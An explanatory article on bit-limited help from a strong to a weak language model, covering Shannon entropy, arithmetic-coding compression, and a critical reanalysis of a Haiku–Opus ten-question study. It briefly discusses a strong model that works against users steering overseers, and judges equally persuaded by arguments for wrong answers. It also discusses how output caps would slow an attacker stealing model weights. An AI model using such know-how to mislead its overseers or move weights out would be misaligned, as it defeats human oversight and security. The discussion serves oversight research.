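# Learning from a stronger AI model through a few bits: what can be transferred, and what an overseer can trust

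## What does it mean to learn from a stronger model in a few bits?

A less able AI model, or a person, can often get help from a more able model. The receiver usually reads the full answer, but can instead receive very little, such as a handful of yes-or-no replies to questions it has chosen. Researchers measure such help in bits, where one bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. The strong model is the one that knows more about the task, the weak model is the one that receives its help, and the bit budget, k, is the most bits the strong model may send.

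People have three reasons to keep that budget small. A company can protect a model's weights (the numbers learned in training, which a thief would need to run a copy) by capping the data that leaves its computers. People who supervise AI systems have limited time, and short messages take up less of it. A strong model that is mistaken or works against its users has fewer ways to steer a listener if it can send only a few bits.

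Time and influence both matter in scalable oversight, meaning methods by which a weaker overseer supervises a more capable AI system. The overseer is the person or weaker model that must decide whether to accept what the strong model says or does. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, use the term more narrowly, for procedures in which a weaker judge produces the signal that trains a stronger AI.

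### Ten answers about a folded sheet of paper

Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, ran exchanges of this kind between two of Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models, with the small Haiku as the weak model and the large Opus as the strong one. In one of their problems, a rectangular sheet of paper 8 inches wide is folded so that corner A lands on a point C on the opposite side. The distance from B to C is 5 inches, and the task is to find the length of the fold.

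In its first attempt, Haiku confused the fold with the segment BC. It then asked Opus ten yes-or-no questions. It asked whether the fold was the same line as BC (no) and whether it was the perpendicular bisector of the segment AC, the line that cuts AC in half at a right angle (yes). It also asked whether C was 6 inches up the left edge of a 10-inch-high sheet (yes) and whether the answer was 5 inches (no). The other six questions covered similar details. Haiku then revised its solution and got the correct answer, 5√5 inches, or about 11.2.

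Opus never stated that number. Haiku's question already contained the phrase "perpendicular bisector", and Opus only confirmed the idea. The remaining steps are school geometry. In Haiku's coordinates A is at (8, 10), B at (3, 10) and C at (0, 6), so the midpoint of AC is (4, 8). A line from B through that midpoint drops two inches for every inch it moves right. It reaches the right-hand edge 5 inches across and 10 inches down from B, so the fold is √(25 + 100) = 5√5 inches long.

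Rinberg and colleagues picked this transcript, the full record of questions and answers, from problems that Haiku first got wrong and then got right. It fairly illustrates the mechanism, but it can't be used to estimate how often it works.

### Bits, entropy and what the receiver already has

The unit comes from Shannon (1948), *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the paper that founded information theory. Shannon treated a message as a selection from a set of possible messages, so the amount of information depends on how many possibilities there were and how probable each one was. It doesn't depend on what the message means or whether it is true, so a false "yes" from Opus would have counted for as many bits as a true one.

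If a quantity X can take several values with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its entropy is

$$H(X) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

and the result is in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0, because nobody learns anything from watching it. In between, *The Physics of Quantum Information* (2012) works through a coin that lands heads seven times in eight. Its entropy is about 0.54 bits, so about 54 yes-or-no questions are enough to establish the results of 100 tosses.

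Asking about each toss in turn takes 100 questions, and the saving comes from asking about several at once. "Were the next five all heads?" has a 51% chance of a yes, which makes it nearly as informative as a yes-or-no question can be. *A Mini-Introduction To Information Theory* (Witten, 2018) explains the formula by counting. A long run of N tosses could come out in 2^N ways, but almost every run that occurs has close to the expected share of heads, and there are only about 2^(NH) such runs, where H is the entropy of one toss. Identifying one of them takes about NH questions that each halve the remaining possibilities.

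The same arithmetic applies to Opus's replies. Ten yes-or-no replies carry at most ten bits, and fewer if Haiku can predict them. If each answer were "yes" with probability 0.8, each reply would carry about 0.72 bits and all ten about 7.2. Rinberg and colleagues point out that a suitable code could use this predictability to bring the average length below one bit per answer.

What matters to a receiver is the uncertainty left over after everything it already has. Conditional entropy measures this. For two quantities X and Y,

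$$H(X \mid Y) = H(X, Y) - H(Y)$$

where H(X, Y) is the entropy of the pair taken together. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017) uses playing cards as its example. The suit of a random card has four equally likely values, which makes 2 bits. Someone who has seen that the card is red has only hearts and diamonds left to choose between, and the conditional entropy of the suit given the colour is 1 bit. The missing bit is what the colour revealed, and Witten calls this difference the mutual information.

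Some of Haiku's ten questions look wasteful. In one, Haiku listed the coordinates of B and C and asked whether they were 5 inches apart, which it could have calculated. In another, it asked whether the answer was 5 inches, the length of BC, after Opus had already said that the fold was not BC. The replies gave Haiku almost no new information, but each used a full bit of the budget.

Shannon's measure doesn't account for the computation needed to reach an answer. For a reasoner with unlimited time, the statement of the folding problem already determines the answer, so the conditional entropy is zero and there is nothing to learn from Opus. Haiku did have something to learn, so the probabilities in the formula have to be the weak model's own, reflecting how likely each candidate seems after the thinking it can actually do. Nobody can read those probabilities off directly for a whole solution.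 Rinberg and colleagues suggest the number of questions required as a practical stand-in for the information gap between two parties. This measure is rough because a clumsy questioner needs more questions to close the same gap.

### Twenty Questions and the shared list

The parlour game Twenty Questions shows how much a few answers can convey. One player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. If every question splits the remaining candidates in half, twenty answers can identify one object among 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. A Polish television version went off the air after two contestants, both mathematicians, began using their questions to halve the dictionary alphabetically.

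The twenty answers give the object's position in a dictionary of about a million entries, so a player without the same dictionary would learn almost nothing from them. If the object is missing from the dictionary, even perfect play ends at the wrong entry. The halving strategy also depends heavily on the game's rule against lying, because one false answer discards the half that contains the object, and no later question can recover it.

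When some objects are more likely than others, the questioner can use fewer questions on average than by halving the number of remaining objects each time. In *Twenty (simple) questions*, Dagan, Filmus and colleagues (2016) study a version in which the answerer first announces the probability of every object. The best strategy then takes, on average, at least H questions and fewer than H + 1, where H is the entropy of the announced probabilities. For example, if four objects have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, asking about them one at a time, from most to least likely, takes 1.75 questions on average, which equals the entropy. Splitting the four into pairs always takes 2.

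For two language models, the shared list is everything that both can already produce, including the English language, school geometry, and common ways of solving problems. Haiku could ask about a "perpendicular bisector" because it already had the concept, and a single "yes" from Opus was then enough to select that idea from the alternatives. If Haiku had never come up with the idea, Opus could not have conveyed it with a yes or a no.

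### The answer, the reasoning and the grounds for belief

"Knowledge" can mean at least three things in such an exchange. One is the final answer, here 5√5. Another is the reasoning that leads to it, which the weak model could use again on a different sheet of paper. A third is the grounds for believing the answer, which could be a check the weak model can carry out, a proof it can follow, or the stronger model's good record. A budget large enough for the answer may be far too small for the other two.

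An example from Rinberg and colleagues, which they use for a different purpose, shows how a weak model can get an answer without the reasoning behind it. Suppose someone asks for the first five decimal places of √17, and the weak model cannot work them out. Seventeen truthful answers to yes-or-no questions are enough to identify them, although Rinberg and colleagues write that no sequence of such questions will help. There are 100,000 possible strings of five digits, so the weak model can ask whether the string is below 50,000, then keep halving the range. Ten answers would still leave about 98 candidates. At the end the weak model has the correct digits but no method for finding them, so it must start again if the next question is about √19.

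Reasoning usually takes more bits to convey. On the geometry benchmark that includes the folding problem, Opus's written solutions averaged 687 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Rinberg and colleagues count at most about 17 bits per token, or roughly 11,400 bits for an average solution. A good code could remove much of that as padding, and a weak model that already knows most of the method needs only the missing step. But if the whole method is new to the weak model, ten bits are not enough to convey it.

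Grounds for belief are harder to measure in bits, because sending more bits does not reliably provide them. Kenton and colleagues tested a set-up in which a strong model chose one of two possible answers and argued for it to a weaker model, which acted as judge and could ask questions. Naming the answer would have taken one bit. The judge received entire arguments, yet it was equally convinced whether the strong model had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. The judges were 2023 and 2024 models with no special training for the role, so the result may not carry over to better ones. It does show that an overseer can receive thousands of bits in favour of a claim and be no better able to tell whether the claim is true.

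In one of the programming transcripts from Rinberg and colleagues, Opus gave Haiku conflicting replies. The task was to write a function that finds the maximum difference between pairs in a list of tuples (short, fixed groups of values). Haiku had taken the difference between the largest and smallest values anywhere in the list. Opus told it not to in the first reply, and confirmed in the second that only values within the same tuple should count. Yet in the tenth, Opus said it was acceptable to flatten all the tuples into a single list, which on the natural reading brings the original mistake back. Haiku got the function right anyway, though nothing in the ten replies indicated which deserved more weight. Code can be checked independently of the exchange by running it on test cases, but an overseer asking about a medical diagnosis or a long-range plan would often have no equivalent check.

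### Which bits count

In the folding example, Haiku's questions ran to well over a hundred words and Opus's answers to ten, but Rinberg and colleagues count only the answers. They argue that the problem, Haiku's first attempt and fixed settings fully determine the questions. Opus's side can therefore run its own copy of Haiku, work out the questions and send back ten bits. This takes extra computation, and it fails if small numerical differences between machines make the copy produce a different question. From then on, the answers no longer match what Haiku asked.

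The total is much smaller if the questions are not counted. Dagan and colleagues calculate that, with n objects in an ordered list, a question of the form "does it come before this entry?" takes about log₂ n + 1 bits to state. For the million-object game, that is about 21 bits of question for one bit of answer. An unrestricted question, which may pick out any subset of the objects, can take on the order of n bits, about a million in this case. Whether to count the questions depends on which resource is scarce. A limit on data leaving a company's computers does not apply to questions coming in, but a person who has to think up the questions spends time on each one.

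The bits a strong model sends are also different from the bits the overseer reads. The two amounts are equal in the ten-answer exchange, but they can be very far apart. Suppose a strong model delivers a 2,000-line program and the overseer reads one 20-line function, chosen at random. Someone guarding the model's weights has to count all 2,000 lines, because any of them could carry stolen data out. Only the 20 lines count if the concern is the overseer's time. But 20 can be a misleading measure of the model's influence, since the other 1,980 lines will still run when the overseer starts the program.

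## How far can a strong model's written answers be compressed?

Ten yes-or-no replies are a tiny fraction of the size of the full answer Opus would write. The exact fraction depends on how much that answer could itself be compressed. Compression is usually measured by the compression ratio, the size of the compressed message divided by the size of the original, so a smaller ratio means more compression. Lossless compression lets the receiver recover the exact text, while lossy compression gives the receiver a different text meant to do the same job.

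### Arithmetic coding with a language model

A language model produces a probability for every possible next token. Arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s, uses those probabilities to encode text as a short string of bits. The sender and receiver run the same model. They start with the range from 0 to 1, and each token narrows it.

Suppose the message is "fold bisects AC" and each word is one token. The model first gives "fold" a probability of 0.5, "line" 0.3 and "paper" 0.2. The sender divides the range from 0 to 1 in those proportions, so "fold" gets everything from 0 to 0.5. The sender then feeds "fold" to the model, which gives "bisects" a probability of 0.8 and "meets" 0.2, so "bisects" gets the first 80% of the current range, from 0 to 0.4. For the third token, the model gives "AB" 0.25, "AC" 0.5 and "BC" 0.25, so "AC" gets the middle half, from 0.1 to 0.3.

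Any number in that final range identifies the message, so the sender picks one that is short in binary. The digits 001 after the binary point cover the numbers from 0.125 to 0.25, which all lie inside the range, so three bits are enough. The receiver's model also assigns "fold" the range below 0.5, and the number falls there, so the first token is "fold". The receiver feeds that token to its model to get the next set of probabilities, then decodes the next token the same way. A real system also has to signal where the message ends.

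The final range is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2 wide, which is the probability the model gave to the whole message. Identifying a range of width w takes about −log₂ w bits, or 2.3 bits here, and the sender rounds up once per message instead of once per token. "Fold" cost 1 bit, "bisects" 0.32 and "AC" 1. If the model had given "bisects" a probability of only 0.1, that token would have cost 3.3 bits. A model that predicts text well therefore compresses it well, because it gives high probabilities to the tokens that actually come up. For a text of n tokens x₁ to xₙ, with q for the model's probabilities, the length is

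$$\text{bits} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 q(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

Averaged over many messages, the length has two parts. Let P be the probabilities with which messages really occur, and Q the probabilities the model gives them. The expected length is

$$H(P) + \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log_2 \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

H(P) is the entropy of the text, and no lossless code can average fewer bits. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average number of extra bits the sender needs when using Q instead of P. It is zero only when P and Q are the same. The coin that lands heads seven times in eight has an entropy of 0.54 bits, but a code designed for a fair coin uses 1 bit for every toss, so the divergence is 0.46 bits.

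When a strong model wrote the text, nearly all of the compressed length can come from the divergence between that model and the receiver's. If Opus always picks its most probable next token, the prompt fixes its reply and the entropy H(P) is zero. A receiver with its own copy of Opus could generate the reply itself and would need no message. If the receiver has a weaker model, it needs −log₂ Q bits, where Q is the probability that model gives the reply, and all of these bits come from the difference between the two models.

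The scheme is fragile because the sender's and receiver's probabilities have to match exactly, and different computers round numbers slightly differently. Rinberg and colleagues restart with a fresh range about every 64 tokens so that small discrepancies can't build up over a long reply. Restarting adds about an eighth of a bit per token. It doesn't correct a token that the receiver has decoded wrongly, and the receiver's model then predicts the next tokens from the wrong text.

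### Better predictions for chat text

If the text has to stay the same, only the divergence can shrink, and that takes a better predictor. Rinberg and colleagues started with Mistral-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, and sorted a large collection of chatbot conversations into ten topics. For each topic they trained an adapter, a small add-on that adjusts the model's weights. Training keeps each original weight matrix fixed and learns two thin matrices whose product is added to it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and the adapter size they used, that means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

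Mistral-7B compressed the conversations to 0.18 of their original size without an adapter, and to 0.09 with the adapter for the right topic. Programming conversations improved the most, from 0.28 to 0.10. An adapter for the wrong topic still reached 0.13 on average, so a little over half of the improvement came from learning what chatbot conversations look like in general.

The receiver needs to know which adapter the sender used. Both sides have the user's prompt, so they can make the same choice from it without sending anything extra. A program that saw only the prompt picked the right topic just 55% of the time, but the average compression ratio was still about 0.097.

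Adapters helped much less on Wikipedia text, where fifty of them lowered the compression ratio from 0.176 to 0.148. Rinberg and colleagues conclude that chat text is about twice as compressible as Wikipedia, but their comparison uses adapters only for the chat text. Without adapters, the ratios are almost equal, at 0.18 for chat and 0.176 for Wikipedia. Chat text seems to contain more patterns that an adapter can learn.

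### Shorter text is denser text

A chatbot's user rarely needs one exact sequence of words, so the sender can also change the text before compressing it. Rinberg and colleagues tried this on 90 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Opus wrote the solutions and Mistral-7B compressed them. A full reply compressed to 0.073 of its original size. Generating ten replies and keeping the most compressible one lowered this to 0.063. Asking Opus to rewrite its solution as succinctly as possible lowered it much further, to 0.039 for a single rewrite and 0.034 for the best of ten.

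The rewrites are harder to compress, character for character. Ordinary solutions are full of phrases like "Step 1" and "Therefore", which a language model predicts easily and which cost almost nothing to send. A succinct rewrite drops them and keeps the equations and variable names, which are much harder to predict. With Haiku as the writer, a typical solution had about 2,100 characters and compressed to 5.3% of its size, while its rewrite had about 590 characters and compressed to 9.5%. Multiplying length by ratio gives 111 for the original and 56 for the rewrite. The total falls by half, because the text gets 3.6 times shorter and only 1.8 times denser. (The paper's text puts the fall at about 40%, but these figures give 50%.)

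The same calculation explains how a rewrite can score 0.039 even though it is denser than the original reply. The denominator has to be the original reply's length. If it were the rewrite's own length, the rewrite would have a worse ratio than the original.

To check that a rewrite kept some of the reasoning, the researchers replaced the final answer in the long solution with question marks before Opus rewrote it. Opus then had to work out the answer from its own short version. The researchers acknowledge that a rewrite could pass this check by leaking clues about the answer without preserving the argument. They also found that picking the most compressible candidate kept accuracy within a few percentage points of picking one at random. They did not test whether a person could follow the short versions.

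### Ten bits as a fraction of what?

An average Opus reply to an AIME problem is 1,083 tokens long. Rinberg and colleagues count each token as 16.61 bits, the base-2 logarithm of a vocabulary of 100,277 tokens, so the reply is about 18,000 bits. Ten bits divided by 18,000 is 0.0006, the lowest compression ratio in the paper.

The 16.61 figure treats every token in the vocabulary as equally likely at every step. Liu (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of how language models communicate with each other, gives about 15 to 17 bits as the most that one token can convey. Real text comes nowhere near that limit. With a suitable adapter, the chat conversations cost about 1.4 bits per token. The ten bits look much less remarkable beside an original that someone has already compressed:

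| What the ten bits replace (average AIME problem) | Size in bits | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Full reply at 16.61 bits per token | about 18,000 | 0.0006 |
| Full reply after arithmetic coding | about 1,300 | 0.008 |
| Succinct rewrite after arithmetic coding | about 700 | 0.014 |
| Final answer alone | about 10 | 1 |

The middle rows are approximate, since they apply the ratios for AIME replies to the average length. The last row uses the fact that there are only 1,000 possible answers, so truthful replies to ten yes-or-no questions, each halving the remaining candidates, would identify the right one. On a multiple-choice test with four options, naming the answer takes only two bits, so a ten-bit exchange is longer than the answer itself.

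The figures for gzip, a standard file-compression program, have a similar problem. One table in the paper gives a ratio of 0.77 on chat text and another gives 0.44. According to a later version, 0.44 is compressed bytes divided by original bytes, the usual measure for such programs, whereas 0.77 divides by the token-based size. The two figures are consistent if a token averages a little over three characters. At 8 bits per character, such a token takes about 26 bits as ordinary text but counts as only 15 bits with Mistral's smaller vocabulary.

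The adapters' compression ratio of 0.09 would be about 0.05 if converted to bytes, although Rinberg and colleagues write that it stays near 0.09 with either denominator. With this conversion, the adapters' compressed output is about 8.5 times smaller than gzip's on both scales. Dividing gzip's 0.44 by the adapters' 0.09 gives a factor of only 5 because it mixes the two scales.

### Exact copies and substitutes

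The paper's main claim is that ten-bit exchanges compress over 100 times better than earlier work with language models. It compares a compression ratio of 0.0006 on AIME with one of about 0.08 on Wikipedia, a factor of about 130. On short programming tasks, the ten-bit ratio is 0.0037, and the factor falls to about 22. Even the factor of 130 is hard to interpret, because the 0.08 comes from a lossless method. That method recovers every character of every article, so the ratio alone describes how well it did. For a lossy method, we also need to know how often the substitute is good enough. In the ten-bit exchange, Opus sends ten bits whether or not Haiku ends up with the right answer, and on AIME Haiku usually doesn't.

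A short exchange saves little if it usually fails and a longer message has to follow. Rinberg and colleagues propose starting with ten bits, sending a rewrite if that fails, and sending the exact text if the rewrite fails too. On the AIME problems that Opus solves and Haiku doesn't, the ten-bit exchange works about 7% of the time. If the other 93% need a rewrite of about 700 bits, the average is 10 + 0.93 × 700, or roughly 660 bits per problem. That gives a compression ratio of 0.037, barely better than sending the rewrite every time.

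"Good enough" usually means that the final answer is correct, but the rest of a reply can change a lot while its final answer stays correct. In *CAVEWOMAN*, Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026) told eight models to answer in clipped language and compared these replies with each model's normal ones. The mildest setting dropped words such as articles, prepositions and conjunctions. A separate model then judged whether the short reply and the normal one implied each other. Across six of the eight models, 51.9% of the short replies were correct but failed this test. The other two models, whose normal replies were already short, diverged less.

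A short reply can't imply details that it leaves out, so some failures are inevitable. But the share of failures rose to 80.4% when Adeyemi and colleagues matched the lengths of the texts, so brevity alone doesn't seem to explain them. The test doesn't show that the short replies contained false statements, and a model answering the same question twice at full length may also give two different arguments. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a correct final answer as proof that compression preserved the explanation. An overseer checking the reasoning may be reading a different argument from the one the model would have given at full length.

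Shortening the question instead of the reply can make the reply longer. When Adeyemi and colleagues removed the same kinds of words from the prompts, three of the four commercial models wrote about 10 to 18 more tokens per reply on average, and the fourth wrote about the same amount. Accuracy also fell. Anyone trying to limit what the strong model sends would do better to leave the question intact.

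### Information per token

Some short messages are much more useful than others of the same length. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (He, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) measures this in systems where one model summarises a long document and a second answers a question from the summary. It estimates the mutual information between the document and the summary, given the question, and divides it by the number of tokens in the summary.

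The estimate compares the summary's probability given its own document with its average probability across all the documents in a collection. A vague summary that would suit any of the documents scores near zero, and one that fits only its own document scores the maximum, which is log₂ N bits for a collection of N documents. With 20 documents, the maximum is about 4.3 bits.

A high score therefore means that a summary identifies its source, but the summary may not be useful. In one test collection of invented patient records, a summary containing only the patient's name could score near the maximum while answering almost no medical questions. In practice, the score tracked usefulness fairly well. On web pages, it had a correlation of −0.84 with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

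Larger summarising models conveyed more information per token. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2.5, an open model, was 1.6 times as accurate as the 1.5-billion version. Its summaries were 4.6 times shorter and carried 5.5 times as much information per token. Each summary therefore held only about 1.2 times as much information in total (5.5 ÷ 4.6), so most of the gain per token came from leaving out words that carried little information. The larger model needed only 1.3% more computation per summary because it wrote much less.

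He and colleagues also found that improving the summariser helped more than improving the model that read the summary. On the patient records, increasing the summariser from 1 billion to 7 billion parameters raised accuracy by 60%, while increasing the reader from 70 billion to 405 billion raised it by 12%. In these systems small models wrote for large ones, so the result could differ when a strong model writes for a weak one, as Opus does for Haiku.

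Of the summaries that failed, 36.3% contained a wrong answer, 33.3% contained no answer and 30.4% lacked some necessary details. A reader may notice that an answer is missing and ask for more, but gets no such warning when a short, dense summary contains a wrong answer.

### Slowing the theft of a model

Rinberg and colleagues wanted to compress a model's replies to limit how much data an attacker could steal. If a company caps the data leaving its data centre at 10 gigabytes, an attacker who has taken over the computers there can't steal more than that over the network, however they broke in. The company can't set the cap below what its customers need, but smaller replies would let it set a lower one.

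As a rough example, suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte and the company running it sends customers one terabyte of text a day, at about two bytes per token. If the company caps outgoing data at that amount, a thief could take the weights in one day. If replies compress to 0.09 of their size, the company can lower the cap to 90 gigabytes a day, and the theft takes 11 days. At 0.039, the ratio for rewritten AIME solutions, it takes about 26 days. At 0.0006 it would take more than four years, but only if ten bits were enough for every request. If the company sends a rewrite whenever ten bits are not enough, the ratio on AIME is 0.037 and the theft takes 27 days.

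These times assume that the thief uses the entire connection and customers get nothing, which someone would notice. A thief who hid in 1% of the traffic would need about three years at the 90-gigabyte cap. The thief could also compress the weights to a quarter of their size, which would cut all of these times to a quarter. Rinberg and colleagues note that weights are generally harder to compress than text, though other researchers are looking for more compressible forms.

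The ten-bit figure also requires that Opus's side can reproduce Haiku's questions exactly. If it can't, the company can let the questions in through a one-way link, and still only ten bits leave. Without such a link, the company has to send out the whole transcript in compressed form. In a test on 90 transcripts, this took 8,132 bytes in total, or about 720 bits each, roughly the size of a compressed rewrite of an AIME solution.

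A cap also does little to protect small secrets. If a company trains a private 200-megabyte adapter for an open model, a thief could send it out under a 90-gigabyte daily cap in about three minutes.

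## How much does a weak model gain from ten yes-or-no answers?

According to Rinberg and colleagues, ten answers from Opus let Haiku close 23% to 72% of the gap between the two models on easier benchmarks and 7% to 38% on harder ones. These figures count every problem that Haiku first got wrong and then got right. But Haiku fixes almost as many of the same problems when it answers its own questions, so Opus's answers account for only a small part of the gain.

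### How the exchange runs

The exchange has three roles. The questioner writes yes-or-no questions, the answerer replies to them, and the solver writes the final solution. In the main experiment, Haiku is both questioner and solver, and Opus is the answerer. Haiku attempts the problem, writes ten questions about its attempt, gets ten replies and revises its solution.

The paper's pseudocode has Haiku ask one question at a time and revise after each reply. But for the main results, Haiku wrote all ten questions in one batch, so the answer to one question could not change the next. The pseudocode also gives Opus the problem and the question but not Haiku's attempt, so if the experiments followed it, Opus was answering questions about a solution it couldn't see.

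Rinberg and colleagues used eight sets of problems whose answers can be checked automatically:

- GSM8K has 1,319 grade-school word problems.
- MATH has harder competition problems, and they used its algebra, geometry and number theory sections.
- AIME has 90 problems from a still harder competition.
- GPQA has 198 graduate-level science questions, each with four options.
- MBPP has 257 short Python tasks, which a program grades by running the code.
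- HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) has 2,158 expert questions from many fields.

Opus can only pass on knowledge that it has. The researchers therefore ran Haiku, Opus and the mid-sized Sonnet once on every problem in the eight sets, and picked out the 557 that Haiku failed and Opus solved. The recovery rate is the share of the problems Haiku first got wrong that it gets right after the exchange.

### Running the same Haiku twice

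The ten-bit count assumes that Opus's side runs its own copy of Haiku to work out the questions. If the two copies write different questions, neither side gets a warning. Opus might answer "no" to "Does the tax apply to the whole bill?" while Haiku takes it as the answer to "Are cups a nonfood item?"

The researchers' data suggest that mismatches would be common on hard problems. They took 39 AIME problems that Haiku had solved and had it try them again, with no exchange. It got 59% wrong. On 30 HLE problems, it got 83% wrong. They had turned off random sampling for the original attempts. If they did the same for the repeats, two runs of the same model on the same problem often ended in different answers. Two such runs are unlikely to produce identical questions.

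Matching the hardware, software, numerical precision and batch size on both sides can make runs identical, but a customer's computer and a company's data centre don't usually match. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (2026), a blog post about the work, says that errors must at least be detectable before a method like this is used anywhere sensitive. A checksum would catch most mismatches. Opus's side could compute 16 bits from its copy of the questions and send them with the replies, and Haiku's side could compare them with its own. This would make the message 26 bits long instead of ten. No checksum is needed with a one-way link for incoming questions.

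### A grocery bill and a wrong "no"

In one of the published transcripts, Haiku's first answer to a problem about a shopping bill was wrong. John buys milk for $2, eggs for $3, light bulbs for $3, cups for $3 and roach traps for $4, and there is a 10% tax on everything that isn't food. The food comes to $5, the other items to $10 and the tax to $1, so John pays $16.

Haiku asked about the calculation step by step. Opus confirmed that milk and eggs are food and that the other three items are not. It also confirmed the $10 subtotal, the $1 tax and the rule that only nonfood items are taxed. In the ninth question, Haiku asked whether $16 was the correct total for $5 of food and $11 of taxed items, and Opus said no. Opus then confirmed that the solution included all five items, and Haiku still gave $16 as its final answer.

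The ninth reply was false, because $16 is the right total, and Haiku got the problem right by ignoring it. Rinberg and colleagues, however, write that the reply revealed an arithmetic error. Haiku had also put $16 in its own question, so if it wrote the questions in one batch, as in the main runs, it had the right total before Opus answered any of them.

The AIME transcript has a similar mistake. The task is to count the polynomials p(x) = x³ + ax² + bx + c, with a, b and c whole numbers from −20 to 20, for which exactly one integer m other than 2 satisfies p(m) = p(2). The constant c cancels out of that equation, so it can take any of its 41 values. There are 18 suitable pairs of a and b, so the answer is 18 × 41 = 738. Haiku asked whether c was free to take all 41 values, and whether the answer was the number of pairs times 41. Opus wrongly answered no to both questions, though the researchers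 describe these replies as correcting a critical error. Haiku still arrived at 738.

In the HLE transcript, Opus made two errors that together gave the right answer. The task was to find the first homology group of the space of all unit-area lattices in the plane. This group roughly describes the loops in the space that can't shrink to a point. Opus wrongly confirmed that the space is equivalent to a simpler one, the modular surface, and that the modular surface shrinks to a circle. The space of lattices does have one such loop, as a circle does, but the modular surface shrinks to a point and has none.

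One of the paper's five transcripts is the programming example in which Opus contradicted itself. The researchers chose the transcripts arbitrarily from successful exchanges that contained both a "yes" and a "no", so we can't use them to estimate how often Opus answers wrongly. The transcripts do show that Haiku can recover a problem even when some of the replies are false.

### What Haiku gains by answering itself

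The exchange gives Haiku ten bits from Opus and a second attempt after writing ten questions about its own work. To separate the effects of the two, Rinberg and colleagues ran the same protocol with Haiku answering its own questions. They call this control BL-CoT, short for bit-limited chain-of-thought.

The table covers the problems that Haiku failed and Opus solved, with averages over three runs. The last column gives the difference as a number of problems.

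| Benchmark | Problems | Haiku answers | Opus answers | Difference (points) | Difference (problems) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 110 | 19.1% | 23.3% | +4.2 | +4.7 |
| MATH algebra | 85 | 28.6% | 27.5% | −1.1 | −1.0 |
| MATH geometry | 51 | 28.1% | 37.3% | +9.2 | +4.7 |
| MATH number theory | 12 | 66.7% | 72.2% | +5.5 | +0.7 |
| GPQA | 15 | 40.0% | 40.0% | 0 | 0 |
| AIME | 34 | 10.8% | 6.9% | −3.9 | −1.3 |
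| MBPP | 44 | 36.4% | 37.9% | +1.5 | +0.7 |
| HLE | 206 | 6.5% | 7.9% | +1.4 | +3.0 |
| All eight | 557 | 19.2% | 21.2% | +2.0 | +11.3 |

The difference between the columns estimates what Opus's answers add. The headline figures of 23% to 72% and 7% to 38% come from the "Opus answers" column alone. The 72% is for number theory, where Haiku reached 67% with its own answers, a gap of less than one problem out of 12. Across all eight sets, Haiku fixed about 118 problems with Opus's answers and about 107 with its own. Opus's answers therefore added about 2 percentage points, or roughly a tenth of all the problems fixed.

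Most of the individual differences are too small to interpret. On number theory and GPQA, recovery rates varied between runs with a standard deviation of 12 to 16 points. The largest difference, on geometry, is bigger than the variation between runs. But all three runs used the same 51 problems, so they can't show whether the result would hold on other geometry problems.

Rinberg and colleagues conclude that on easier benchmarks most of the recovery comes from asking questions, while on harder ones the stronger model's answers matter more. The table supports the first claim but not the second, since the three largest differences are all on easier benchmarks and the control did better on AIME.

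The team's analysis of the transcripts also suggests that much of the improvement comes from Haiku checking its own work. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* reports that in 31% of recoveries, Opus answered "yes" to every question, so none of its answers pointed to a mistake. If Haiku had expected each "yes" with 80% probability, the ten answers would have carried only about 3.2 bits in total. In these cases, Haiku seems to have found the error just by checking its solution step by step.

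In another 37% of recoveries, Opus confirmed most of the questions and corrected one or two misconceptions. A single bit can be very useful when Haiku's question already contains the mistake. In one word problem, someone pressed a button "10 times more" than a fourth friend. Haiku had mistakenly taken this to mean adding ten times the friend's presses. It asked whether that was right, and Opus said no.

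The experiments lack a simpler control in which Haiku tries the problem again without writing any questions. The researchers selected problems that Haiku failed in a single run, and some of those failures were probably bad luck. Haiku's answers to hard problems can change a lot from one run to the next, as the repeated AIME and HLE attempts show. Some of the 107 recoveries in the self-answer control may therefore have happened even without the questions.

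### Did Opus have the correct answer?

Rinberg and colleagues describe the main runs in two incompatible ways. In the main text, they write that the answerer had the benchmark's correct answer, called the reference answer here. In an appendix, they write that the main results used Opus's own solution and that a separate run used the reference answer. They also repeat the main ten-question figures in that appendix, in a comparison with longer exchanges, and again describe them as using Opus's own solution.

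Whether the answerer had the reference answer matters because a strong model in real use has none to consult. If the answerer always had it, then Haiku also had it when answering its own questions, and the control measured more than the effect of a second attempt.

The separate run with the reference answer gave a similar overall result. Calculated from its percentages, Haiku recovered 123 of the same 557 problems with Opus's answers and 110 with its own, a difference of 2.3 points. Results on individual benchmarks changed much more. On geometry, where Opus's answers had their largest advantage in the main table, Haiku recovered 19 of the 51 problems with Opus's answers and 21 with its own.

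The researchers also tested a version that ensured the answerer relied on its own solution. Average recovery across the eight benchmarks fell from 26.6% to 22.0% with Opus answering and from 23.9% to 21.9% in the control, so Opus's advantage shrank from 2.7 points to 0.1.

That version also added a judge, a model that scored Haiku's revised solution from 1 to 10 after every five questions and ended the exchange if the score was 7 or higher. On algebra, the judge ended 98.7% of exchanges early, nearly always after five questions. Haiku often got five answers instead of ten, so the missing reference answer may not explain the whole drop.

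Rinberg and colleagues conclude that most of the drop came from taking the reference answer away from the answerer. Follow-up runs suggest that the judge was not the main cause. Raising the passing score to 9 cut early stops from 90% to 61% on GPQA and from 51% to 7% on HLE. Haiku got more replies as a result, but average recovery with Opus answering fell slightly, from 15.0% to 14.7%. Giving the judge the reference answer, while Opus still relied on its own solution, raised recovery only to 15.6%.

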